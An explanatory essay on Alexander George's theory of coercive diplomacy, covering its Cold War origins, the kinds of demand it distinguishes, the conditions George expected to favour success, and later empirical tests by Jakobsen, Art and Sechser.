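# Alexander George's theory of coercive diplomacy: origins, variants and conditions for success

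## What did George mean by coercive diplomacy, and why did he limit it to defence?

In October 1962 the United States demanded that the Soviet Union take its missiles out of Cuba, blockaded the island and threatened stronger action. The Soviet government withdrew the missiles without a war. Alexander George (1920–2006), an American political scientist, called this approach coercive diplomacy. A government backs a demand with a threat, and at most a little force, to persuade an opponent to stop or undo something it has already begun. Statesmen had done this for centuries, but George thought nobody had systematically set down how it works and when it fails.

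George worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the American armed forces, from 1948 to 1968, according to his obituary in the Mountain View Voice. He then taught at Stanford until 1990. The United States Institute of Peace, in *Institute Mourns Passing of Former Fellow and Friend Alexander George*, traces his studies of conflict to RAND's research on the Vietnam War. The theory first appeared as a book in *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy* (1971), which George wrote with David Hall, who was also at Stanford, and William Simons, an air force colonel.

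### Korea, Kennedy and the lesson of Cuba

The background to the book was the Korean War of 1950–53, in which President Truman tried to use force for limited ends without setting off a much larger war. In *Presidential Control of Force*, George (1967) blamed one of the war's worst defeats on an October 1950 directive that left General Douglas MacArthur, the field commander, to judge whether to press on if Chinese troops appeared. MacArthur marched towards the Chinese border, and a Chinese offensive in late November forced his army into a long retreat. George concluded that a president has to decide what losses and risks an objective is worth, and then control the military tactics that increase those losses.

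Other Americans took a different lesson. In his 1998 talk *The Role of Force in Diplomacy*, George described a "Never-Again" school, which wanted the country either to fight for decisive victory or to stay out, and a "Limited War" school, which expected more wars like Korea and wanted to be ready for them. President Kennedy's policy was closer to the second. His predecessor's government had threatened "massive retaliation", a nuclear response even to local attacks, and critics doubted that anyone would believe the threat. In March 1961 Kennedy asked Congress for weapons that a president could use with deliberation and discrimination. George and colleagues thought this doctrine called for careful use of force but gave officials no way to judge whether a dispute was worth the risk, and no theory of how a limited threat changes an opponent's mind.

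After the success in the Cuban missile crisis, some officials and commentators decided that such crises were mostly a test of national resolve, and that a weaker opponent would back down if the president looked determined enough. George and colleagues thought this misreading may have contributed to President Johnson's decision to bomb North Vietnam in 1965. That same year, George's RAND memorandum *Some Thoughts on Graduated Escalation* compared Vietnam with three earlier crises and pointed to the difficulty of coercing four opponents at once: the Viet Cong, Hanoi, China and the Soviet Union.

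It is hard to establish how far the Cuban missile crisis shaped the bombing of North Vietnam. Daniel Ellsberg, who had taken part in American policy-making in both crises, examined the question in a paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam* (1970). He had doubted the connection until he reread Robert Kennedy's memoir of the missile crisis, in which the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, recommends the blockade as limited pressure that could be increased as needed. Officials had argued for gradual bombing in almost the same terms in late 1964. The similarity is only suggestive, and George and colleagues regarded Johnson's policy as largely improvised.

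Most of Ellsberg's paper is about why Cuba was such a poor model for Vietnam. Words and naval manoeuvres had moved the Soviet Union, the strongest opponent in the world, yet officials expected, correctly, that nothing short of bombing would affect North Vietnam, a small agricultural country, and that bombing would probably fail too. Ellsberg explained the difference by what Washington was demanding. The Soviet leaders controlled the missiles, could remove them without endangering their own regime, and had reason to think the Americans would otherwise destroy the missiles themselves. In Vietnam the "items" to be removed were people Hanoi had sent south, the United States had no means of removing them itself, and the struggle was vital to Hanoi's leaders. The American public was also so divided that the Johnson administration never spelled out precise demands. Ellsberg was writing against Thomas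 Schelling and Herman Kahn, the best-known theorists of coercion. George's book had yet to appear, but his diagnosis of Vietnam overlaps a good deal with Ellsberg's.

### Three versions of the theory

The 1971 book compared three cases, Laos in 1961, Cuba in 1962 and North Vietnam in early 1965, and drew from them a first list of conditions that favour success. George previewed the revised edition in *Forceful Persuasion*, which that edition's preface dates to 1991 and the publisher's catalogue to February 1992. *Forceful Persuasion* covered seven cases, from Pearl Harbor to the Persian Gulf, and put more weight on perception. In it, George concluded that effectiveness "rests in the last analysis on psychological variables" (quoted in Levy 2008, *Deterrence and Coercive Diplomacy*).

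The full revision was the second edition, George and Simons's *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy* (1994). It updated the three old case studies and added four: American pressure on Japan in 1941, on Nicaragua and Libya under President Reagan, and on Iraq after its seizure of Kuwait in 1990. The historian Paul Gordon Lauren contributed a chapter on ultimatums since the Napoleonic Wars. The first edition had conflated the abstract logic of coercion with the particular strategy that a government has to build from it. George now separated the two and added a third type of demand.

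### The definition

George and Simons restrict coercive diplomacy to "efforts to persuade an opponent to stop or reverse an action". The opponent will comply if it believes the threatened harm outweighs the benefit of continuing, so the threat has to be credible and severe enough. The coercing power may also offer a concession or assurance that makes compliance easier to accept. This assumes the opponent understands the message and weighs it sensibly, and George warned that real governments often do not.

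Deterrence uses threats to prevent an action that has not yet begun, whereas coercive diplomacy responds to one already under way. The two can overlap. When Kennedy demanded that communist forces in Laos advance no further, he was asking them not to take the next town, and George and colleagues admitted that this was perhaps as much deterrence as coercive diplomacy. They still kept the older, narrower meaning of deterrence and placed the two strategies along one continuum.

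Blackmail differs from coercive diplomacy in its purpose, which is to extract something from a victim who has done nothing to provoke the threat. The 1971 book compares it to a robber talking his victim into handing over his money peacefully.

Schelling had already introduced a broader word, compellence, for threats meant to make an opponent act. George and his colleagues noted that both of the demands they distinguished in 1971 would count as compellence under Schelling's definition. In 1994 George gave two reasons for avoiding the term. It does not separate defensive from offensive threats, so it covers a robber's threats as well as those of an owner who wants his property back. It also implies relying entirely or mostly on threats, and George wanted to leave room for persuasion and compromise. On this second point the two men differed only in degree, since Levy says George stressed inducements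 more strongly than Schelling did.

Finally, coercive diplomacy differs from the quick, decisive use of force, which soldiers have traditionally preferred. An army that destroys the enemy's capacity to resist doesn't need to change the enemy's mind. Israel's victory over Egypt and its allies in 1967 is one of the book's examples. Coercive diplomacy tries to change the opponent's will and leaves most of its capabilities intact. Levy accepts this distinction in the short term but observes that damaging an opponent's forces also changes what it will want to do next, so the two approaches become harder to distinguish over a longer conflict.

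Not every restrained response to an encroachment is coercive diplomacy. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, the United States flew in supplies and did not threaten to escalate. George and colleagues call this a test of capabilities, because the outcome depended on whether the airlift could carry enough. If Washington had threatened to force the roads open, it would have become a test of resolve, and therefore coercive diplomacy.

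Coercive diplomacy may still include some force, though a crisis can also end without any. George called this force exemplary, meaning just enough force, of the right kind, to show resolve and make the threat of further force more believable. George and Simons show that a small step can have a large effect when a credible threat backs it, using the example of Kennedy's order in April 1961 that American military advisers in Laos, who had been posing as civilians, put on their uniforms. A reprisal may look the same from outside, but it is meant only to punish, whereas exemplary force is meant to warn the opponent that worse will follow unless it complies. Governments do not always make clear which they intend, and historians then struggle to tell the two apart.

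### Three kinds of demand

In 1971 George and his co-authors distinguished two types of demand. Type A is a demand that the opponent stop short of its goal, and Type B is a demand that it undo what it has done. The second edition added Type C, a demand for a change in the opponent's government, on the view that the opponent's hostile behaviour will not end otherwise. Type C draws on Bruce Jentleson's study of Nicaragua.

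| Type | Demand on the opponent | Cases, as George and Simons class them |
|---|---|---|
| A | Stop short of the goal | Laos, Vietnam, Libya |
| B | Undo the action | Japan in 1941, Cuba, Kuwait |
| C | Change the government | Nicaragua |

The order runs from easier to harder because the opponent's will to resist depends on how much it thinks the coercing power is asking of it. Giving up territory already taken is harder than halting, and surrendering power is harder still. But even halting can be a great deal to ask of a government that believes it is about to win.

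Levy supplies a psychological reason for the ranking. According to prospect theory, an account of how people choose under risk, people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains and gamble more readily to avoid a loss. An opponent told to withdraw has to accept a loss rather than just give up a possible gain, as it would by stopping. But people measure gains and losses from a reference point that need not be the present situation. A government still trying to recover land it lost years ago may experience a demand to stop as a loss too, which would narrow the gap between Types A and B.

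Actual crises do not always fit a single type. The blockade of Cuba was meant to stop further shipments (Type A), while the demand to remove the missiles already there was Type B. The first edition describes the distinction as blurred in the case of Vietnam, but the second simply lists Vietnam under Type A.

### Who counts as the defender?

George limited coercive diplomacy to defence more strictly over time. In 1971 he described blackmail as the offensive use of the same strategy and left it out of the study. By 1994 he had made the restriction part of the definition. He argues for it directly only in brief, saying that it is useful to distinguish defensive threats from offensive ones. A more substantial reason appears in the findings of the 1994 edition, where George and Simons argue that a state resisting a clear violation of international norms has a legitimacy that wins it support at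 home and abroad, deprives the opponent of backing, and may help persuade the opponent that its position is indefensible.

"Defensive" means defending some status quo, but the parties to a conflict seldom agree on which one. This makes the Vietnam War hard to classify. If the status quo was a separate South Vietnam, Hanoi was encroaching and American bombing was an attempt to make it stop, but if the status quo was a single Vietnam, which Hanoi claimed to be restoring, the Americans were encroaching.

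Ellsberg opens his paper by saying that in 1964 North Vietnam was guiding and supporting the insurgency in the South in ways "corresponding exactly" to American involvement in the Bay of Pigs invasion, the failed landing by Cuban exiles in 1961. He does not develop the comparison or direct it at George's definition, but it makes the problem hard to dismiss. If sponsoring an armed movement against a neighbouring government is an encroachment when Hanoi does it, it is also one when Washington does it. This changes how the missile crisis looks as well, because the Soviet missiles are a threatening innovation if the account begins in the summer of 1962, but if it begins with the Bay of Pigs, Moscow can say that it was protecting an ally from a second invasion.

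Levy goes further and argues that the theory describes aggressors just as well, citing Hitler between the Rhineland crisis of 1936 and the invasion of Poland in 1939. Hitler made a series of specific, limited demands, backed each with an open or implied ultimatum, offered assurances that he would ask for nothing more, and compromised when he met resistance. His conduct matched nearly everything in George's account except the defensive purpose. George conceded part of the point. He wrote that a demand that another state change its government stretches coercive diplomacy "to its outer limits", because it may blur the difference between defensive and offensive threats. Levy would call such demands coercive diplomacy without reservation, but would expect them to fail more often.

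George's distinction still has some merit. Levy notes that George, in his work on deterrence with Richard Smoke, denied that every attempt to preserve a status quo is wise or desirable, so the distinction does not morally endorse whoever holds the ground. Levy's own analysis also implies that an offensive demand is harder to enforce, because the target fights harder to avoid a real loss and because legitimacy favours the target. Outsiders can identify the defender fairly easily when an army has crossed a recognised border, as Iraq's did in 1990. But George and Simons acknowledged that covert support for irregular forces makes responsibility much harder to assign, and Vietnam is a clear case of this.

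The distinction between defensive and offensive coercion is therefore more useful as a variable than as part of the definition. How far a demand departs from a baseline that the opponent and third parties accept should affect its chance of success. But both kinds of coercion use demands, threats and inducements in the same way, and George's definition mainly describes the cases he chose to study, in all of which the United States was trying to counter what it saw as a threat.

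### How George built the theory

George wanted to produce knowledge that officials could use. Richard Goodwin, a former adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, had concluded in a 1968 review of Schelling's work that crises involve too many variables for any systematic theory, and that a theory might even be dangerous if it gave leaders a false sense of control. George and his colleagues accepted most of these concerns but rejected Goodwin's conclusion. Officials already generalise from past crises, often from a single one, and a theory could help them diagnose a new situation by showing how it resembles earlier cases and how it differs. For that purpose, George preferred a rich theory with many variables and modest verification to a well-tested one with only a few variables.

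The researchers asked the same questions about each of a small number of cases, such as what the coercing power demanded, how much each side cared, and whether the opponent felt that time was short. They judged from the historical record whether each condition was present, reconstructed how it had affected the outcome, and compared successes with failures. George later formalised this approach as "structured, focused comparison", which Levy dates to the 1974 book with Smoke. It yields conditional generalisations, which state that a factor favours success in some circumstances. With only three cases in 1971, George did not claim that any factor was necessary or sufficient.

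The presidents themselves had no such theory. George and colleagues said explicitly that Kennedy improvised in both Laos and Cuba, and that "coercive diplomacy" was their own reconstruction of what he had done. George and Simons ruled out a circular use of the theory that such a reconstruction invites, which is to infer from a failure that the threat cannot have been credible enough. An explanation needs evidence of how both governments reached their decisions, and evidence from the opponent's side is usually the hardest to get.

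## Under what conditions did George expect coercive diplomacy to work?

George argued that a government has to consider its demand and the pressure needed to achieve it together, because a larger demand makes the opponent resist harder. The demand also affects how far the coercing power will go, since governments run greater risks for something vital than for something they would merely like to have. Coercion is much more likely to work when the coercing power cares more about the outcome than its opponent does, which George called an asymmetry of motivation in its favour.

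A government can tilt this balance by asking only for what is essential to itself and avoiding demands that threaten the opponent's vital interests. George and colleagues argue that if Kennedy had demanded an end to all Soviet military and political influence in Cuba, Moscow would have resisted much harder than it did over the missiles alone.

The other way is to offer a carrot, which makes compliance easier for the opponent to accept. The carrot can be a small face-saving gesture or a concession large enough to settle the whole dispute. It has to be as believable as the threat, because the opponent may suspect that the coercing power will break its promise once the crisis is over. A government in a weak position may even rely more on the carrot than on the threat, to gain at least something.

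George and Simons treat the carrot as one of four choices in designing a strategy, along with what to demand, whether to create urgency and what punishment to threaten. It is also one of their two means of creating an asymmetry of motivation. Neither the 1971 nor the 1994 list of conditions includes it separately, so a reader who looks only at the lists could underrate it. In *Coercive Diplomacy*, Jakobsen (2007) makes the carrot a requirement. He expects the strategy to fail against a highly committed aggressor without a carrot, an assurance that no new demands will follow, a deadline, and a credible threat to defeat the opponent quickly and at little cost.

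George looked for conditions that had favoured success in the past because he did not think this logic could predict the outcome of a crisis. Prediction would require measuring the size of the demand, the opponent's will to resist and the force of the threat, and working out how they interact, which he considered difficult and perhaps impossible.

### The eight conditions of 1971

George and colleagues judged whether each condition on the first list was present in Laos, Cuba and Vietnam. They called these judgements impressionistic and added that some conditions they marked as missing in Vietnam may have been present in a weak form.

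| Condition | Laos | Cuba | Vietnam | In the 1994 list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong American motivation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Asymmetry of motivation favouring the United States | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Clear American objectives | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sense of urgency | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adequate domestic support | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, with international support added |
| Usable military options | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
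| Opponent's fear of unacceptable escalation | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Clear terms of settlement | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Strong motivation and usable military options were present in all three cases, so neither can explain why Vietnam turned out differently. George considered a military option usable only if a president could apply force in a controlled and discriminating way, which is a stricter test than having a powerful army. The condition of domestic support depended on how much support the president believed he had, and Johnson doubted from the beginning that he had enough.

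A clear objective helps the coercing power choose its methods. Kennedy's advisers had trouble deciding among their military and diplomatic options until he settled on getting the missiles out of Cuba as his only objective. A consistent objective also makes the opponent more likely to believe that the coercing power is serious. In early 1965 the Johnson administration was pursuing several aims and trying to send messages to several audiences, which made its demand on Hanoi rather unclear.

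In Laos the asymmetry of motivation originally favoured the communists. Kennedy offset it by giving up the Eisenhower administration's aim of driving communist influence out of the country and settling for a neutral Laos. In Cuba the asymmetry already favoured Washington, but Khrushchev had misjudged Kennedy's determination, and Kennedy had to correct that impression before his threats could work. In Vietnam Johnson had little room for compromise because both sides thought the question was who would govern the South. Some American officials also misjudged which side was more motivated, assuming that Hanoi wouldn't risk its new factories for the sake of a Viet Cong victory.

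A coercing power conveys urgency most easily when it feels that urgency itself. Kennedy wanted the missiles out of Cuba before they became operational, and after an American U-2 reconnaissance plane was shot down over the island, he feared he was running out of time to avoid a war. In Laos his deadline depended on how far the communist forces advanced rather than on a date, and he refused to specify the limit, partly to hide how much ground he was prepared to lose. In both crises he also used a series of diplomatic meetings to convey urgency. Johnson had less reason to hurry, because the war in South Vietnam would have continued even if Hanoi had immediately met his demand to stop helping the Viet Cong.

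Fear of escalation depends more on what the opponent expects to happen next than on what the coercing power has already done. Beijing and Hanoi seem to have read Kennedy's order about the advisers' uniforms in Laos as a possible first step towards large-scale intervention, and they agreed to negotiate within days. The air raids on North Vietnam were a much bigger military action but had less effect. Hanoi did worry about further escalation, but it doubted that Washington would bomb without limit or invade, and it cared too much about the South to give way.

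Clear terms of settlement differ from a clear objective, because a government may know what it wants without having worked out what each side must do and how compliance will be checked. Precise terms show the opponent what it can keep, a point George took from Schelling. They also make it harder for the opponent to agree in principle and then renege over the details. Kennedy asked for a verified ceasefire in Laos before any conference met, and his terms for Cuba were also specific enough to verify. George and Simons later added that the opponent may want precise terms to protect itself against further demands from the coercing power. Precision does not help, however, when the terms are worse for the opponent than the punishment.

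### What changed by 1994

George and Simons dropped usable military options as a condition because Lauren's chapter and some of the newer cases had shown that a government can apply pressure without military means. They added strong leadership and international support. Their main example of leadership is Kennedy, who chose a limited objective in Cuba and kept firm control over American forces. They thought strong leadership on the other side helped too. Khrushchev controlled his diplomats and the commanders of the ships bound for Cuba, whereas Japan's government in 1941 had only limited control over its generals in China.

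The second edition's text refers to eight conditions, but its table has nine rows because it lists domestic and international support separately. Addison (1997), in *Coercive Diplomacy American-Style*, counts nine in the same list. A short summary of George's *Forceful Persuasion* on the book site Literal suggests that he had made most of the revision by the time he wrote that book. The summary includes international support and leaves out usable military options. It also doesn't mention the carrot or strong leadership, though it may be too brief to list every condition.

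In 1971 George and colleagues singled out three conditions as especially important: asymmetry of motivation, urgency and fear of escalation. The 1994 edition adds a fourth, clear terms of settlement. According to George and Simons, the Laos and Cuba cases met all four conditions, and no other case clearly met more than one. They still did not claim that any condition was sufficient, and with very few exceptions they did not call any condition necessary.

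Their seven cases produced two successes, three failures and two ambiguous results. The table below also shows which cases involved an ultimatum, meaning a specific demand with a deadline and a strong, credible threat. In a tacit ultimatum, actions and circumstances convey the deadline or the threat.

| Case | Ultimatum or tacit ultimatum? | Carrot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1941 | Yes | Modest | Failure |
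| Laos, 1961–62 | Yes | Substantial | Success |
| Cuba, 1962 | Yes | Substantial | Success |
| Vietnam, 1965 | No | Late offer of economic aid | Failure |
| Nicaragua, 1980s | No | Little or none | Ambiguous |
| Libya, 1985–86 | No | Little or none | Ambiguous |
| Iraq, 1990–91 | Yes | Little or none | Failure |

In Nicaragua the Reagan administration backed the contras, rebels who were fighting the left-wing Sandinista government. Officials in Washington disagreed about the aim, Congress and the public gave little support, and almost all foreign governments condemned the policy. The Sandinistas eventually accepted a formula that Central American leaders had devised for ending the crisis, but it is hard to say how much American pressure contributed. George and Simons think Washington could have achieved most of its regional security aims in 1984 if it had offered suitable assurances and not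 held out for the Sandinistas' collapse.

The Libyan result is unclear for other reasons. The United States bombed selected targets in Libya in 1986 to pressure Muammar Qaddafi to stop supporting terrorist groups. He then kept quiet for several months, but nobody could establish how much influence he had over the groups or how long the effect of the raid lasted. Several European allies that had refused to impose sanctions before the raid adopted some afterwards, so it may have changed their policy more than Qaddafi's.

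The United Nations began by gradually tightening economic sanctions on Iraq. In late November 1990 the Security Council switched to an ultimatum that gave Iraq until 15 January 1991 to leave Kuwait. President Bush had a clear objective and unusually strong support at home and abroad. His officials worried that Saddam Hussein would announce a partial withdrawal to weaken the coalition, but he did not. Saddam apparently expected Arab politics and Islamic feeling to break up the coalition, and he may have found the demand too humiliating to accept. George and Simons acknowledge that the evidence about his thinking was too limited to be sure.

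These results leave open whether coercive diplomacy needs an ultimatum. Both successes involved one, but so did two of the three failures. George and Simons doubted that ultimatums were essential, but Libya and Nicaragua, the two cases that might have settled the question, had no clear outcome. They preferred urgency as a condition. This is awkward because, by their own definitions, there are milder forms of coercive diplomacy that convey no urgency, in which the coercing power raises the pressure gradually or takes one step and waits for its effect.

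Offering a carrot fits the outcomes about as well as any condition on the list. Kennedy made substantial offers in both successes, and George and Simons report nothing comparable in the other five cases. Seven cases are too few to show that these offers were decisive, especially since several other conditions fit the outcomes equally well. Still, given this fit, it is odd that the table has no separate row for carrots.

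### How the oil embargo of 1941 led to war

Japan is the case in which coercion ended with an attack on the coercing power. The United States wanted Japan to leave China. Japan depended heavily on American oil, but Roosevelt and his advisers held off cutting the supply for some time because they knew that doing so would be a serious provocation and might lead Japan to seize new supplies in the Dutch East Indies.

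The oil embargo began in late July 1941, when Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state who chaired an interdepartmental committee on foreign funds, refused to grant the licences Japan needed to buy oil. This contradicted Roosevelt's decision, which he had communicated only loosely, but he let the refusal stand. George and Simons treat this as a failure of leadership, because careful control over the oil supply could have been the administration's most useful incentive.

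The embargo amounted to a tacit ultimatum. Washington didn't need to set a deadline, because Japan's armed forces could not fight indefinitely without fuel. But the demand was extreme, since Japan would have had to abandon its conquests in China and its hopes of dominating the region. Its leaders thought they could either get the oil restored through negotiation or go to war, and they decided to fight by early December unless Washington softened its terms. When the talks failed, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies. Its leaders knew that the United States was stronger, but they preferred a very risky war to the certain failure of their ambitions.

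Urgency forced Japan to decide, but the size of the demand made war look like the better choice. In Cuba, Khrushchev was also short of time, but he could end the crisis with a limited concession. The embargo had a further disadvantage as a threat because it had already begun, so Japan could not avoid the harm by leaving things as they were.

George and Simons speculate that a temporary compromise, which the Roosevelt administration considered in late November and then rejected, might have drawn a different response from Japan's civilian leaders. Britain and China would have strongly opposed it. In a note, they concede that war may have been inevitable given Japanese imperialism and America's own expanding interests, in which case the embargo affected only the war's timing and circumstances.

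### Why perception mattered more than skill

Asymmetry of motivation, urgency and fear of escalation all have to exist in the opponent's mind. A coercing power can be fully determined and still fail, as Bush did, if the opponent doesn't believe it is determined. Conversely, George and colleagues point out that an opponent might give way because it overestimates how urgently the coercing power wants a settlement. In their view, American perceptions mostly explain why a president tries coercive diplomacy, while the opponent's perceptions do more to explain whether it works.

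A government needs an accurate picture of the leaders it is dealing with. Some of Kennedy's advisers had studied the old Bolshevik doctrine of retreating from overwhelming danger, and they correctly judged that Khrushchev could pull back. Some of Bush's officials wrongly expected Saddam Hussein to seek a compromise once he faced a credible threat of war. When information is poor, officials tend to assume that the opponent reasons as they do. Johnson said privately in April 1965 that Ho Chi Minh could not resist his offer of aid, although Hanoi probably saw it as a bribe to abandon the Viet Cong.

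George thought that skill of this kind could exploit favourable conditions but could not make up for their absence. In 1971 he answered critics who believed that Johnson had bombed too slowly and too weakly, and that a stronger form of coercion would have succeeded. George replied that Johnson never really had that option, because he was asking Hanoi to give up a victory it thought was close, his support at home was uncertain, and he had reason to fear that heavier bombing would bring China into the war. The administration handled the strategy ineptly, but George thought its main mistake was trying coercive diplomacy in a situation unsuited to it.

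This is a convincing account of Vietnam, though the general claim is harder to define precisely. George also held that a government can create some of the favourable conditions itself. Kennedy improved the balance of motivation in Laos by reducing his demand, and most people would call that skill. Adding strong leadership to the list in 1994 further blurs the distinction between conditions and skill, because Roosevelt's failure to supervise Acheson then counts as a missing condition, though it could equally count as bad execution. The claim is most plausible if skill means signalling, timing and bargaining technique. Even done well, these are unlikely to help a government that insists on something its opponent would rather fight for than give up.

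## Have George's conditions held up against later evidence?

George drew his conditions from seven crises, which also supply most of his evidence for them. The United States was the coercing power in all seven. George and Simons knew how each crisis had ended when they judged which conditions were present, and hindsight can distort such judgements. For example, a historian who knows that Khrushchev withdrew his missiles will readily conclude that he feared escalation. Saddam Hussein's refusal to leave Kuwait makes it look as if Saddam did not fear it.

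George answered that he was offering conditional generalisations for diagnosing a new crisis, not predictions, and a few well-studied cases may be enough for that. Levy similarly defends George and Smoke's book on deterrence, which contained no clear successes. He argues that a set of failures can still show the different ways a strategy fails, although it would be a poor basis for testing hypotheses. This defence is incomplete, because an official who finds two conditions missing needs to know whether either absence is serious enough to justify abandoning the policy, which is a question about causes.

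The four most important conditions were all present in both successes, and no other case clearly had more than one. Comparing the seven cases therefore can't show whether all four conditions contributed to success or whether one was mainly responsible.

George never claimed that any single condition was sufficient. He also used process tracing, which reconstructs step by step how a decision was made and can partly separate the effects of different conditions. According to Levy, Kennedy signalled very early in the Laos crisis that he would compromise, and only later made occasional military threats. The communist side agreed to negotiate within days after the American advisers put on their uniforms, which suggests that the threat achieved something the offer had not.

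Urgency raises a problem of definition. George distinguished four forms of coercive diplomacy:

- An ultimatum combines a specific demand, a deadline and a strong, credible threat.
- A tacit ultimatum conveys the deadline or the threat through actions and circumstances.
- In a gradual turning of the screw, the coercing power threatens at the outset to raise the pressure step by step, with no urgent deadline.
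- In a try-and-see approach, it takes one step and waits for the effect before deciding on another.

Gradual turning of the screw and try-and-see lack urgency by definition, so the claim that urgency favours success partly repeats the observation that both successes involved an ultimatum. George and Simons can partly answer this objection because urgency did not guarantee success. Japan was short of time in 1941 and chose war. They also treated urgency as something the opponent feels, so events can create it even when nobody sets a deadline. On that definition, a researcher needs evidence of the opponent's thinking and can't infer urgency from the form of the threat alone.

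Levy also objects to how George selected his cases. George studied only crises in which a government tried coercive diplomacy, and governments presumably try it when some conditions already favour it. Those conditions will then appear in both successes and failures and look unimportant. Strong American motivation, present in all three cases in the 1971 study, may be an example.

### Later cases and success rates

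Robert Art and Patrick Cronin extended George's work in *The United States and Coercive Diplomacy* (2003). Their contributors examined American policy against terrorism and in Somalia, Bosnia and Kosovo, Haiti, the Taiwan Strait, North Korea and Iraq. According to Norton's (2004) review, Art concluded that coercive diplomacy fails about two times in three. Four of Art's six guidelines for governments came from George, and Norton thinks the new cases reconfirmed them. The two Art added are that force works better when it shows opponents that their plans will fail than when it only inflicts limited pain, and that a government should not try coercive diplomacy unless it is willing to go to war.

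This is encouraging for George, but it is not an independent test, because the cases were again American and the contributors again knew the outcomes. Norton complains that the contributors did not follow a common format, which weakens the comparison between cases that George's method was meant to provide. He also questions some of the classifications. He thinks the first phase in Somalia looks more like deterrence, and that the 1993 missile strikes on Iraq may have been a simple reprisal. In the chapter on Korea, William Drennan argues that it was North Korea that successfully coerced the United States.

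Jakobsen used a larger set of cases to test his shorter list of requirements: a credible threat of quick defeat, a deadline, an assurance that no new demands would follow, and a reward for complying. He counted each round of bargaining separately and found 37 Western attempts between 1990 and 2005 to stop aggression, terrorism or weapons programmes. He classed an attempt as a success if the opponent complied while it could still have fought on. Only five successes lasted, and only two of those, in Haiti and Libya, came without any use of force.

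All seven attempts that met Jakobsen's requirements produced at least temporary compliance. But his tables contradict his claim that coercive diplomacy is certain to fail without them. Two of the five lasting successes, against Iraq in 1996 and Libya in 2003, did not meet all the requirements, and neither did six of the ten temporary ones. George's refusal to call his conditions necessary looks wiser. Jakobsen also had to decide afterwards which threats had been credible and which weak, so hindsight is a problem for his study too.

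*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) is the largest collection, with 210 cases in which a state explicitly demanded a material change from another state and threatened military force. The target complied fully in 87 cases, or 41.4 per cent. Threats succeeded in 81 of 162 cases (50 per cent) when accompanied by a mobilisation or other show of force, compared with 6 of 48 (12.5 per cent) when they were not. This fits George's view that a small military step can make a threat more believable, although governments that mobilise may also care most about the dispute.

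Sechser's data can't test most of George's conditions because they do not record deadlines, inducements or how motivated each side was. They also include many threats that George would have called blackmail, such as Japan's demands on its neighbours in the 1930s, which are the main reason Japan is the most frequent challenger in the data.

| Study | Cases | What counts as success | Success rate |
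|---|---|---|---|
| George and Simons | 7 American attempts | The authors' judgement | 2 of 7 (29%) |
| Art | Mainly American attempts since 1990 | The contributors' judgement | About 1 in 3 |
| Jakobsen | 37 Western attempts, 1990–2005 | Lasting compliance without full-scale force | 5 of 37 (14%) |
| Jakobsen, with temporary successes added | The same 37 | Any compliance without full-scale force | 15 of 37 (41%) |
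| Sechser | 210 military threats by any state, 1918–2001 | Full compliance | 87 of 210 (41%) |

Much of the variation in success rates comes from definitions. Jakobsen's rate triples if temporary compliance counts as success. It also depends on how he counts cases. He divides the Bosnian war into seven rounds, and only the seventh was a lasting success. A researcher who treated Bosnia as one crisis could record one success and no failures.

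Researchers also disagree about how much force a coercive success can involve. Bratton (2005) notes in *When Is Coercion Successful?* that one scholar codes the 1991 Gulf War as a failure, because Iraq would not leave Kuwait without a fight, while another codes it as a success for coercive air power, because Iraq retreated before anyone had to occupy the whole country. Researchers are similarly divided over Kosovo in 1999. Art and Cronin's book treats NATO's bombing campaign as a failure. Norton objects to this, and Jakobsen counts the Serbian withdrawal after the bombing as a costly success.

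Some failed threats were never meant to work. Art observed that leaders may attempt coercive diplomacy only to persuade their public that they have tried everything short of war. Sechser gives the example of Austria's ultimatum to Serbia in July 1914, which Austrian leaders hoped Serbia would reject. His dataset, which begins in November 1918, includes insincere threats because the target can't always recognise them at the time. Counting them lowers the success rate, but their failure is weak evidence of how well a sincere attempt would do.

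George's seven cases are also too few to give a meaningful success rate. If the true rate were 41 per cent, seven randomly chosen attempts would include two or fewer successes almost 40 per cent of the time.

### Why do powerful states' threats fail?

Sechser found that challengers with higher military spending than their targets succeeded in 36 per cent of cases, while those with lower spending succeeded in 60 per cent. A critic on the political science blog Duck of Minerva objected that these figures would make military weakness an asset in coercion. Sechser attributes the difference to powerful states making larger demands.

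He models this in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*. The target owns something worth 1, and the coercing power demands a share of it. If the target refuses, they fight a war over all of it, and the coercing power wins with probability *p*. A target whose cost of fighting is *c* can expect 1 − *p* − *c* from war, so it will accept any demand up to *p* + *c*. A coercing power that knows these values demands that much, and there is no war. A stronger coercing power gets a larger share, but its threats don't succeed more often.

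Threats can fail when the coercing power is unsure how costly the target would find a war. Suppose that the coercing power's chance of winning, *p*, is 0.6, and that war would cost a tough target 0.05 of the value of what is in dispute and a weak one 0.2. Both would accept a demand for up to 0.65 of what is in dispute, but only the weak target would accept 0.8. If war would cost the coercing power 0.1, it does better on average by demanding 0.8 whenever it thinks the chance of facing a tough target is below one half. Greater strength makes this gamble more attractive. If *p* rises to 0.7, the target's costs rise by half and the coercing power's cost falls by half, the coercing power will demand the most a weak target would accept even when it thinks the chance of a tough one is as high as 64 per cent.

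The prospect of future disputes gives the target another reason to resist. A weak target that accepts a demand of 0.8 reveals its weakness and can expect an equally large demand next time, but if it refuses, it can pass for a tough one. If a second dispute is worth half as much to it as the present one, it will now accept a demand of no more than 0.725. In *Goliath's Curse* (2010), Sechser argues that the coercing power can compensate the target for this loss of reputation with a side payment or a smaller demand, but that military strength makes the information problems worse.

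Sechser illustrates the bargaining problem with the Soviet demands on Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted territory and bases to protect Leningrad, thought Finland would not dare to resist, and moderated his terms only slightly. Finland refused and was defeated in the war that followed. It ceded more than Stalin had first demanded, but the Soviet Union lost perhaps 127,000 soldiers.

Sechser's argument supports George's advice more than it challenges it. George advised governments to limit their demands and offer inducements, and Sechser explains why a strong government is tempted to do neither. His argument also explains why a simple count of outcomes can make strength seem not to help. But his 2011 dataset records the subject of each demand, not its size, so it can't show directly that stronger states asked for more.

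### When the opponent expects punishment anyway

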